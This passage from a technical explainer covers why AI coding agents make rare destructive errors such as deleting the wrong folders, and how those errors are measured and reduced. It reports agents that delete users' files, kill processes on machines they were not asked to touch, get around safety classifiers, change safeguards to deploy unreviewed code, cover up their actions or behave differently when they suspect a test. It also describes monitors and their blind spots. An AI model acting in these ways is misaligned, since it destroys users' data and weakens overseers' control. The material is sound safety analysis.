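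Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still self-conditioned. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, because the models used up their context sooner and sometimes made new errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but a running total is unusual because the latest answer contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent shown only its recent turns may no longer have the user's earlier instruction to keep `~/data`.

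Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add up more than six. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a better guide to the effect of reasoning than to how long today's agents remain reliable.

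### Do agents repeat their mistakes?

Keeping a running total is very different from repairing software, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, so these percentages are suggestive at best.

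A figure from software engineering has the same problem. GPT-4's edits in an early coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The failed edit may have made the next one worse, or some files may have been harder to edit, which would explain both failures.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) more directly measured how the record of a failed tool call changes the probability of repeating it. It tested six models with 0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters. In all six, telling the model that a call had failed made the same call more likely. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the context, and marking it as a failure raised the probability further. The far larger models that run commercial coding agents may instead become less likely to repeat a call after the same message.

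Experience of errors can also help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones. The rate was 76.0% for later errors of the same type and 47.5% for those of a different type. These rates measure recovery, not how often errors occur, so they don't contradict self-conditioning. They do mean that a history containing a mistake and its correction may affect an agent differently from one containing only the mistake.

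Deleting a mistaken command from an agent's history does not undo the command's effects. If an agent creates a folder in the wrong place and the harness removes that command from the history, the folder is still there, but the agent has no record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from artificial histories with no outside environment. It reports that cleaning the history makes matters worse if the error's effects remain.

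Some abilities may also decline over a long session while others don't. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a record they had seen before, process the current input and keep a count. Recognition errors rose over the run, but processing remained stable, and the models made no counting errors unless the experimenters inserted irrelevant text before each step. The additional recognition errors came from having to remember records from further back and from mistaking new records for old ones. The models were no worse at recognising a record from a given distance back late in the run than early on.

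An agent cleaning up after itself has to recognise which files it created, perhaps hundreds of steps ago. If it mistakes the user's file for one of its own, it may delete the file. Such misjudgements could become more common late in a session even if slips did not.

### The half-life model

Evidence from complete agent tasks initially seemed to favour a constant hazard. With the fixed risk per human minute assumed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent's success rate falls like the radioactivity of a sample:

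S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the half-life is one hour, the agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

The same model gives the longest task an agent can complete with any required success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

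If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the longest task it can complete with 99.9% reliability is about 1/693 of its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time (ln 0.999 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.00144). METR estimated a half-life of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which gives a limit of about five seconds. An agent with a ten-hour half-life would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 52 seconds.

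In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely. The hazard stays constant if k is 1, which gives the half-life model, rises if k is higher and falls if k is lower. The agents' values of k clustered around 0.6, which would make the hazard after an hour about a fifth of what it was after the first minute. For people doing the same tasks, k was about 0.37, which means the hazard fell even more steeply.

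The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated time limits for high reliability. With k = 0.6, the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls from five seconds to less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any real task. Another curve that fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull gives a 99% time limit 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls these limits "deeply uncertain".

The mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier could also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. If the agent has a 10% chance of failing in each minute of half the tasks and a 1% chance in each minute of the other half, the average hazard starts at 5.5%. After an hour, the agent has failed at almost all the hard tasks, so nearly every surviving run is on an easy one. The average hazard has then fallen to about 1%, even though the hazard within each task hasn't changed.

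Zhao proved that a hazard rising within each task can also produce the same overall curve. Running an agent on each task several times provides more information, because differences in difficulty make runs of the same task turn out alike. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, this method pointed to a rising hazard. But it assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one, which was not true in Zhao's number experiment.

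METR's data record whether the agent completed each task, not the step at which it went wrong, so they can't show whether the risk of failure at each step rises during a task or whether longer tasks are harder from the start.

### Clean-up comes last

If most of an agent's destructive commands happen near the end of a session, the agent may make errors more often by then, or it may just do most of its deleting then. Agents create temporary files as they work and remove them when they finish. Several of the deletions described earlier happened during a clean-up, including those of Sebastien Guillemot's home directory and the Cursor user's D: drive.

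Take a session of 1,000 steps that includes 100 deletions, 80 of them in the last 100 steps. Every deletion has the same one in 10,000 chance of hitting the wrong target. These numbers are invented, but they show how large the effect can be:

| Part of the session | Steps | Deletions | Risk per deletion | Risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine-tenths | 900 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
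| Last tenth | 100 | 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

The risk per step is 36 times as high in the last tenth of the session, although the agent is as reliable as before. A graph of destructive errors by step would rise sharply at the end, while the rate of errors per deletion would stay constant.

Late deletions are more error-prone than earlier ones only if they make up a larger share of the wrong deletions than of all deletions. If 80% of all deletions fall in the last tenth of a sequence and 80% of the wrong ones do too, late deletions are no more likely to be wrong than earlier ones. If 90% of the wrong ones fall there, there are nine late errors for every earlier one but only four late deletions for every earlier one, so a late deletion is 2.25 times as likely to be wrong.

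Error counts and error rates also differ in other kinds of agents. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), searching for information was the most common activity in the runs but had the lowest error rate. A large number of search errors would mostly reflect how much the agents searched.

Even a higher error rate per deletion wouldn't prove that the agent had deteriorated. A clean-up command is often harder to get right than a deletion in the middle of the work, because it may cover ten folders instead of one, use a wildcard, or rely on a variable the agent set hours earlier. Sessions that reach step 900 may also involve larger and more confusing projects.

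Investigators can also date an error too late. Suppose an agent stores the wrong path in a variable at step 10 and deletes the files at that path at step 900. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which a correct action could still have turned the failed run into a success, which here would be step 10. Finding that step is difficult. *TrajAudit* (2026), an automated tool for diagnosing failed coding runs, found the right step in 19–26% of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54–57% when it was near the middle. When such tools miss an early error, they may instead identify the later step where its effects become obvious.

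There is good evidence that a model's own errors can cause more errors if it doesn't reason first, and that distant details become harder to remember. But there is no comparable evidence that an agent becomes more likely to get a given deletion wrong as a session goes on.

### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could keep the deletion task the same and change only what comes before it. The experimenters would ask the agent to delete three named folders on a disposable computer. Some runs would begin with that request, and others would reach it only after hundreds of steps of unrelated work. The files, the current folder and the wording of the request would be the same in every run.

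Four versions would distinguish the main causes:

| Before the deletion request | Compare with | A higher error rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | |
| 500 correct steps | Nothing | Long-context decline |
| 500 steps that include mistyped commands with no effect on the disk | 500 correct steps | Self-conditioning |
| 500 steps that include errors and leave misplaced folders behind | 500 steps with harmless errors | Confusion caused by the state of the disk |

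The two middle versions would need histories of equal length, or the experiment would again fail to separate long-context decline from self-conditioning. If all four versions had the same error rate, the late clustering in real sessions would have to come from when agents delete things or how difficult those deletions are.

Each set of files should appear in every version, so that the experimenters compare early and late deletions of the same files. They can then use Zhao's paired test. If the earlier history makes no difference, the early deletion in each pair should do better about as often as the late one. The experimenters could also ask for the clean-up after every 50 steps instead of once at the end, so that deleting files is no longer tied to finishing the task.

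Records of real sessions could provide a second check. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a model that gives each step its own baseline risk and then adjusts for other factors. It studied when agents chose to end an episode, but an adapted version could study destructive errors:

ln(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + β · x_t

Here h_t is the hazard at step t, α_t is the baseline for that step, and x_t describes the action, such as whether it deletes anything, how many targets it has and whether it uses a wildcard. The weights β show how much each feature matters. If α_t rises near the end in a model without x_t but stays level in a model with it, the timing and type of deletions explain the rise. If α_t still rises with x_t included, something about being late in the session may be raising the error rate.

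A capable agent might delete the right three folders thousands of times in a row, which would leave no errors to compare. The experimenters could make mistakes more common by giving the folders names that differ by one digit, or by placing a folder literally named `~` beside them. This test would show whether errors become more frequent later in a session, but the measured error rates would be much higher than in ordinary use.

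## How rare destructive errors are measured

An agent could delete the right folders 10,000 times in a row and still be too dangerous for a company whose users run a million deletions a day. If one deletion in 100,000 goes wrong, those users will lose the wrong folder about ten times a day. Yet a test of 10,000 deletions will contain no errors about 90% of the time.

### Scoring commands as right or wrong

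Some tests of command-line skill ask a model to translate an English request into a Bash command, and a program then checks whether the command is correct. This check is difficult because very different commands can produce identical results. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) gives the example of commands written with `awk` and `sed`, two text-processing programs. Changing a single flag, however, can produce a vastly different result.

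Comparing a command's text with a reference answer can mislead. `find logs -delete -name '*.tmp'` contains the same words as the safe version in a different order, so it would get a perfect score for shared words even though it deletes the whole folder. Language models that judged commands without running them did about as well as conventional text comparison. Running the commands and having a language model evaluate the outputs gave the right verdict 95% of the time.

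For deletions, the grader also has to inspect the disk. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf ./build ~` can produce the same empty output. A grader that is wrong in one case out of 20 can't measure an error that happens once in a million cases, because its mistakes would far outnumber the real errors.

Average accuracy would hide destructive errors even if the grader were perfect. Suppose two models each complete 92% of their tasks and so get the same score. The first fails the other 8% because of mistyped options. The second fails 7.9% for the same reason and deletes the user's home directory in the remaining 0.1%.

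In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that this was a new high, ahead of 88% for Anthropic's Mythos, but he doubted that the result was generally indicative. The same model deleted Matt Shumer's files that July.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If an agent makes a destructive error with probability p in each of N independent trials, the compounding formula puts the chance of no errors at about e^(−Np). To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

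e^(−Np) = 0.05, so p = −ln 0.05 / N ≈ 3/N

If an agent completes N trials without a destructive error, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/N. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would have been less than 5%. After 3,000 trials without an error, the rate could still be one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes three million trials without an error, or about 4.7 million if one error occurs. At a minute per trial, three million trials would take one computer almost six years, or 1,000 computers about two days.

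Even large published tests fall well short of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which the model could falsify data labels. The model falsified none in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, it could still falsify labels in up to about one in 6,700 runs.

Comparing two models takes more trials, because a tester needs dozens of errors to show that one model makes half as many as the other. If the error rate is one in a million, the tester needs tens of millions of trials for each model.

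The trials also have to resemble real use. If an agent makes three million deletions without error in ordinary projects, that is almost no evidence of how it will handle projects that contain a folder named `~`.

### Reading the probability directly

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can measure the chance of an unlikely token without waiting for the model to produce it. If the model gives `~/` a probability of one in ten million after `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/`, the tester can find that figure with a single calculation. Ordinary testing would need about 30 million trials without the error to show that its probability is no higher than that.

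The tester has to add up the probabilities of every harmful continuation, including `~/`, `$HOME`, `/home/ana` and thousands of others. Any continuation the tester leaves out counts as zero. The tester must also apply the same temperature and filters as the real system. Even then, the total would miss a fault like Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, which dropped the most likely token after the model had scored it.

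The result applies to only one context, meaning one particular request, project and history. The agent's overall risk is the average over all the contexts it meets:

P(error) = average over contexts c of P(harmful continuation | c)

Suppose the probability of a destructive error is one in ten million in most projects but one in two in projects that have a folder named `~`, and that one project in 100,000 has such a folder. The average probability is then about one in 200,000. Nearly all of it comes from the projects with that folder, which a sample of 1,000 projects would almost certainly miss.

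Outside testers may also be unable to get the probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used them to make its tests of Claude Mythos 5 more realistic, but it relied on nonpublic access from Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing risky situations more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in 100,000 contains a folder named `~` and that an agent deletes the home directory in a tenth of the clean-ups there. If it never does so elsewhere, the overall rate is one in a million. A tester runs 2,000 trials, half of them in projects with such a folder, and about 100 go wrong. These projects are 50,000 times as common in the test as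 in real use, so each error counts as 1/50,000 of an error:

100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000 = 1/1,000,000

The tester in this example already knew which projects were risky and how common they were. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied methods that look for risky inputs automatically. They estimated how often a model using greedy decoding would output a particular token, given random text of a certain kind, such as English or hexadecimal strings.

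On small models, two importance-sampling methods had average errors of 2.2 to 3.3 (lower is better), compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for methods that extrapolate from the numbers inside the network and 6.5 to 6.9 for guessing a constant. The results varied greatly with the type of text. On hexadecimal strings, one importance-sampling method had an error of 2.0 for one of the models, while the other method's error was 6.8.

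*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest errors, so the estimate falls to zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because a network's internal numbers include extreme outliers that distort the calculation. Auditors may miss a real danger if the estimate is too low, or spend their time on the wrong problem if it is too high.

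That paper proposes splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester gives each case a score for how close it comes to the error and sets several levels. If a tenth of cases reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for six levels, the probability of reaching the last is one in a million:

0.1⁶ = 0.000001

The tester might estimate each factor of 0.1 from about 1,000 trials, for a total of about 6,000. This works only if the score rises gradually on the way to the error. A score based on the command's text wouldn't rise gradually, because one token can turn a correct list of folders into one that ends with `~/`. The probability of that token would be a better score, because it can rise from one context to another long before the model writes the token.

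Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce a certain behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 deletion tasks has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million tasks will have a one in 100 chance.

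This approach covers broader kinds of behaviour than the single tokens that Wu and Hilton studied, but its forecast is accurate only if the trend continues. If none of the first 10,000 tasks includes a project with a folder named `~`, the forecast would miss the jump in risk when one appears.

### Restarting from risky moments

Another way to reduce the number of trials needed is to cut off a transcript just before an agent's destructive action and let an agent continue from there many times. Errors are common at such moments, so a few hundred restarts are enough. If an agent acts destructively in 20% of 400 restarts, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

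Anthropic used this method in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Its researchers searched internal Claude Code transcripts for cases in which a model had deleted files, killed running jobs or used forceful Git operations without explicit permission. They had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each generate one new action from the point just before each destructive one, and a language model judged whether the new action was destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, reports that 18–25% of Mythos Preview's new actions were destructive, compared with 40–48% of Opus 4.6's, depending on which model's transcripts the test used.

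These percentages are far higher than the rates in ordinary use, because an agent has to reach a risky moment first:

P(destructive action) = P(risky moment) × P(destructive action | risky moment)

Restarting an agent from a moment where it could act destructively measures how often it does so from there, but not how often sessions reach that moment. If one session in 10,000 reaches such a moment and the agent then acts destructively 20% of the time, one session in 50,000 includes a destructive action.

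The choice of transcripts can also bias the comparison. Transcripts from Opus 4.6 are included only if Opus 4.6 acted destructively in them, so they contain the situations it handles worst. Another model may handle those situations better and have different weaknesses. Anthropic found this effect in earlier experiments, and for its June 2026 test of Mythos 5 it gathered transcripts from several models and averaged the results across them.

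The June test also let each model take up to eight actions. A model can look at a folder in its first new action and delete it in its third, which a one-action test would miss. Eight seemed to be enough, because in preliminary experiments fewer than 2% of runs had their first destructive command after the eighth action. Claude Opus 4.7 simulated most of the tool responses, using a long description of each environment to keep the responses consistent, and then judged the results.

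Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to act destructively, and both were more likely to do so than Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to do more damage, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic called this an apparent regression but said destructive behaviour was rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged. At 1%, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day would have about one flagged session every two working weeks. Some flagged actions, such as bypassing a Git check, may not destroy anything.

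### Anthropic's simulated production test

The Mythos Preview card also describes a test in which a model takes over a half-finished task that is difficult to complete without side effects. The model is under time pressure and can't ask a human for guidance. Another language model simulates the results of the first model's commands, so the test puts no real data at risk.

A model can fail this test by taking a destructive action or by giving up too easily, which Anthropic grades as "ineffective". To pass, it has to investigate the problem and try to solve it without doing anything destructive or highly risky.

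*Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These totals combine destructive and ineffective actions, so the fall from 25.0% to 0.8% doesn't mean that destructive actions became 31 times rarer. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of trials and was ineffective in another 0.5%. Both rates were the lowest among the models tested.

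The June card assesses destructive actions with the restart test instead, so the two cards' results don't form a single series. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on destructive actions. It reports that monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure measures a different problem, since an agent can delete the wrong folder without getting around any restriction.

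Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade to Fable in November. The earlier scores don't necessarily apply to Fable 5.2, especially because Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 despite being more capable.

Monitoring real use can reveal much rarer behaviour than either test. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says automated monitoring found clear cases of a model covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. But a monitor can miss real cases and flag harmless transcripts. If it flags one harmless transcript in 10,000 and the true rate is one in a million, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

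### OpenAI's deployment simulations

OpenAI's deployment simulations start from ordinary past tasks instead of moments that ended badly. For the GPT-6 Astra test, the company's researchers chose 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. They removed the final turn of each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to make those responses more accurate.

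An automated monitor then graded the model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behaviour is low in severity, such as overstating confidence. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling a monitoring system, or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

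OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. It found similar increases when it monitored real use within the company, which suggests that the simulation had detected a genuine change. In one example, described earlier, Sol substituted three other virtual machines for the ones the user had named and ran a clean-up on them, killing active processes and forcibly removing working copies of code. It later acknowledged that changes not yet recorded in Git might have been lost on one of the machines.

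GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on the same set of tasks:

| Result on 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs whose reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The difference in severity-3 flags is too large to plausibly be chance. If the flags are independent, the 95% ranges are roughly 0.11–0.17% for Sol and 0.04–0.09% for Astra. The zeros at severity 4 are much weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one in 18,000, even if the monitor catches every case.

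Sol did worse than GPT-5.5, so Astra's improvement over Sol doesn't show how Astra compares with GPT-5.5. The scores in the two cards don't show this either, because OpenAI used different tasks and increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

A model may behave more carefully if it suspects it is being tested, and Astra mentioned this possibility in its reasoning more often than Sol did. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the Astra simulation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

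OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulations can predict how often a model will misbehave after release. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. In a similar check for disallowed content, however, the errors were larger in the rarer categories.

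The Astra card includes a separate test of realistic office work, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files or accounts that are easy to confuse. Without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. With those instructions, which are included by default for users, both rates were 0.0%. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in its tests may still be unreliable in other settings. OpenAI also tests whether its models overwrite a user's changes, and Sol scored slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on this test.

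### What the tests reveal about slips

Most of these tests measure misjudgements. Anthropic's production scenario tempts a model to choose a harmful plan, and the model passes by choosing a better one. But a model could just as easily type a stray `~/` while carrying out a sensible plan. The office test is more likely to catch such slips, because easily confused files and accounts could cause copying errors, but a total for destructive actions doesn't separate those errors from bad decisions.

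OpenAI's monitor looks for misalignment by judging the model's reasoning. If the reasoning says "delete only the build folder" but the command also deletes `~/data`, the reasoning contains no sign of a problem. The monitor might notice the extra path if it compares the command with the plan, but it still might not flag the error, because a slip isn't misaligned behaviour in the usual sense. All four severity-3 examples that OpenAI published for Astra were misjudgements, such as changing a safeguard to deploy unreviewed code, and none involved deleting files.

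Restarts could help distinguish slips from misjudgements, because resampling would almost never repeat a very unlikely token. Opus 4.6 acted destructively in at least 40% of restarts on average, so at least 40% of the transcripts must have given it a substantial chance of doing so. An unlucky token in the final command can't alone explain those cases, though an earlier slip in the plan could have caused some of them. The other transcripts could include slips, but the average doesn't show how many. A rate for each transcript would show which deletions almost never recurred.

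Simulated tools can also miss unexpected shell behavior. In Bash, `HOME=/tmp/t rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home directory. A language model simulating the result may make the same mistake as the agent and report that the temporary folder is gone, so the judge would see a successful clean-up.

A simulation can also have too few trials to catch a rare error. If an agent makes a slip like the stray `~/` once in ten million commands, a simulation of 54,218 tasks with 20 commands each has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

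A test designed for slips would use requests with only one reasonable interpretation, such as "delete `tests`, `patches` and `plan`, and nothing else". The agent would work in a real shell on a disposable computer. A program would compare the disk before and after, and count as an error any missing file that the request did not allow the agent to delete, regardless of the agent's reasoning. To measure errors too rare to appear in the trials, the tester would also record the probability that the model would add another path after `plan/`, across thousands of different projects and plans. Recording these probabilities for the leading commercial models would require their developers' cooperation.

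## Changing how tokens are chosen

Without retraining the model, developers can change the software that picks each token so that it ignores unlikely tokens, blocks tokens that break a rule, compares several versions of a command, or pauses when a token looks doubtful. These methods work well against slips, but most do little about false beliefs, and some make a wrong deletion more likely.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

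Take an agent that has written `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/`, which is all the user wanted to delete. The first row of this table gives invented probabilities for what comes next, and the others show how four common rules would change them:

| Rule | End the command | ` docs/` | ` logs/` | ` ~/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 90% | 6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
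| Temperature 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Top-p, set to 0.95 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, set to 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The chance of ` ~/` falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 815,000, but not to zero. Top-p keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches the chosen level. Here the first two add up to 96%, so the software discards the others. Min-p discards every token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the highest probability. At a setting of 0.1, the cut-off here is 9%.

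Top-p can occasionally keep a very unlikely token. If the token that ends the command had a 94.9% probability and ` ~/` came second with 0.2%, top-p would keep both, because the first alone would fall just short of the 95% threshold. Min-p would drop ` ~/`.

If the agent's plan wrongly described `~/data` as temporary, ` ~/data` might have the 90% probability and ending the command only 6%. The numbers in the table would stay the same, because the rules use only the probabilities. The agent would delete `~/data` every time with greedy decoding or min-p, 99.4% of the time with a temperature of 0.5, and 93.75% of the time with top-p. All four rules would raise the chance of this deletion above the original 90%.

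Researchers disagree about whether min-p is better than the older rules. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that it consistently produced better and more varied text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the earlier paper had left out a third of its human judges' scores, all for sampling with temperature alone. In 12 comparisons with temperature-only sampling and top-p, min-p scored significantly higher in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

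Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, at 31 temperatures. Min-p did about as well as the other methods when each had the same number of settings to try. The original team responded with a second human study, in which min-p did better mainly under conditions where scores were lower overall.

Neither paper tested shell commands, where the order in which software applies the temperature and the cut-off may matter more than the choice of cut-off rule. At a temperature of 3, which both human studies included, the chance of ` ~/` in the table would rise from 0.1% to 5.6%, and the chance of ending the command would fall to 54%. Min-p at 0.1 would then have a cut-off of 5.4% and keep ` ~/`. If the software applied min-p before the temperature, it would remove ` ~/`.

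Developers using leading commercial models often can't change these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p whenever reasoning is on, and they can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores all three settings, and Google plans to have future models return an error for requests that include them. Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6.

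Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends keeping temperature at its default of 1.0 because lower values can make Gemini 3 loop or reason less well. People who run a model with public weights on their own computers can still use any rule they like for choosing tokens.

### Blocking tokens that break a rule

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar or rule. A grammar, in this sense, is a formal description of all the text that counts as valid. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general method, which repeats the same steps for each token:

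1. A program called a completion engine reads the text so far and works out what the grammar allows next. For example, JSON, a common format for tool calls, requires a value after `"command":`.
2. The engine checks each token in the vocabulary and produces a mask, which has a 1 for every token that could continue valid text and a 0 for every other token.
3. The software sets the probability of each token marked 0 to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 100%, and draws one. If the mask leaves two tokens with 60% and 20%, they become 75% and 25%.

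This method works with greedy decoding or any other way of choosing tokens, but *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that it needs the model's probabilities. Developers who can't access those probabilities have to use whatever constraints the model's provider offers.

The usual option is a JSON schema, which lists the fields a tool call can contain and their types. OpenAI uses such schemas to define a tool's parameters, and Anthropic offers a "strict" mode for tool calls. A shell tool's schema might require a text field named `command`, and `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` would satisfy that requirement.

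Restricting an agent to tokens that fit a Bash grammar would not block most destructive commands, because they are usually valid syntax. A complete grammar would also be difficult to write. *NL2Bash* (2018) explains that Bash's grammar covers only the overall structure of a command line, and that individual commands can have their own rules for options.

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* tested constrained decoding, cleaning up the output's format, putting examples in the prompt, and further training. These four methods improved accuracy by up to 32%. They were meant to fix commands that had the wrong format, used the wrong program or broke Bash's syntax, but a command with a stray `~/` has none of these faults.

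Some constraints enforce rules beyond syntax. In TypeScript, a programming language, each value has a type, such as number or text, and a program with mismatched types fails to compile. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) blocked tokens that would cause a mismatch. This more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased the number of programs that worked.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the comparison with the same six models and found that the constraint usually led to fewer working programs. On one set of problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

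The researchers blame a type checker that rejected some valid programs. For example, TypeScript allows a function to call another that appears later in the file, but the checker didn't support this. When a model began to write such a call, the software pushed it towards text it would rarely have produced, and the model sometimes ran out of time or tokens before finishing. In experiments with a syntax constraint that accepted every valid program, constrained decoding improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

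An incomplete constraint on deletions could do more harm than a failed program. Say the user wants to delete `docs/`, but the developer's list of permitted folders has `data/` and not `docs/`. After `rm -rf`, the model assigns a probability of 99% to ` docs/`, 0.5% to ` data/`, and the rest to other blocked folders. The mask leaves only ` data/`, rescaling raises its probability to 100%, and the agent deletes the wrong folder. To prevent this, the constraint should always let the model abandon the command.

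#### How masking distorts the probabilities

A mask blocks a token only if no valid text could follow it, so it allows a token even when the model is unlikely to continue with valid text. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows the effect with strings of five binary digits. The model assigns all 32 strings the same probability, but the grammar allows a string that starts with 0 to continue only with more 0s. That leaves 17 valid strings, `00000` and the 16 that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time and must then write `00000`, so that string gets a probability of 1/2.

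Something similar could happen with folders. In this invented example, the mask permits only two targets, `tests/` and `/srv/old`. After `rm -rf tests/`, the model is equally likely to end the command or write ` /srv/`. If it writes ` /srv/`, then without the mask it would continue with `data` 99% of the time and `old` 1% of the time. Because the mask blocks `data`, the agent deletes `/srv/old` in half of all runs, compared with 0.5% without the mask.

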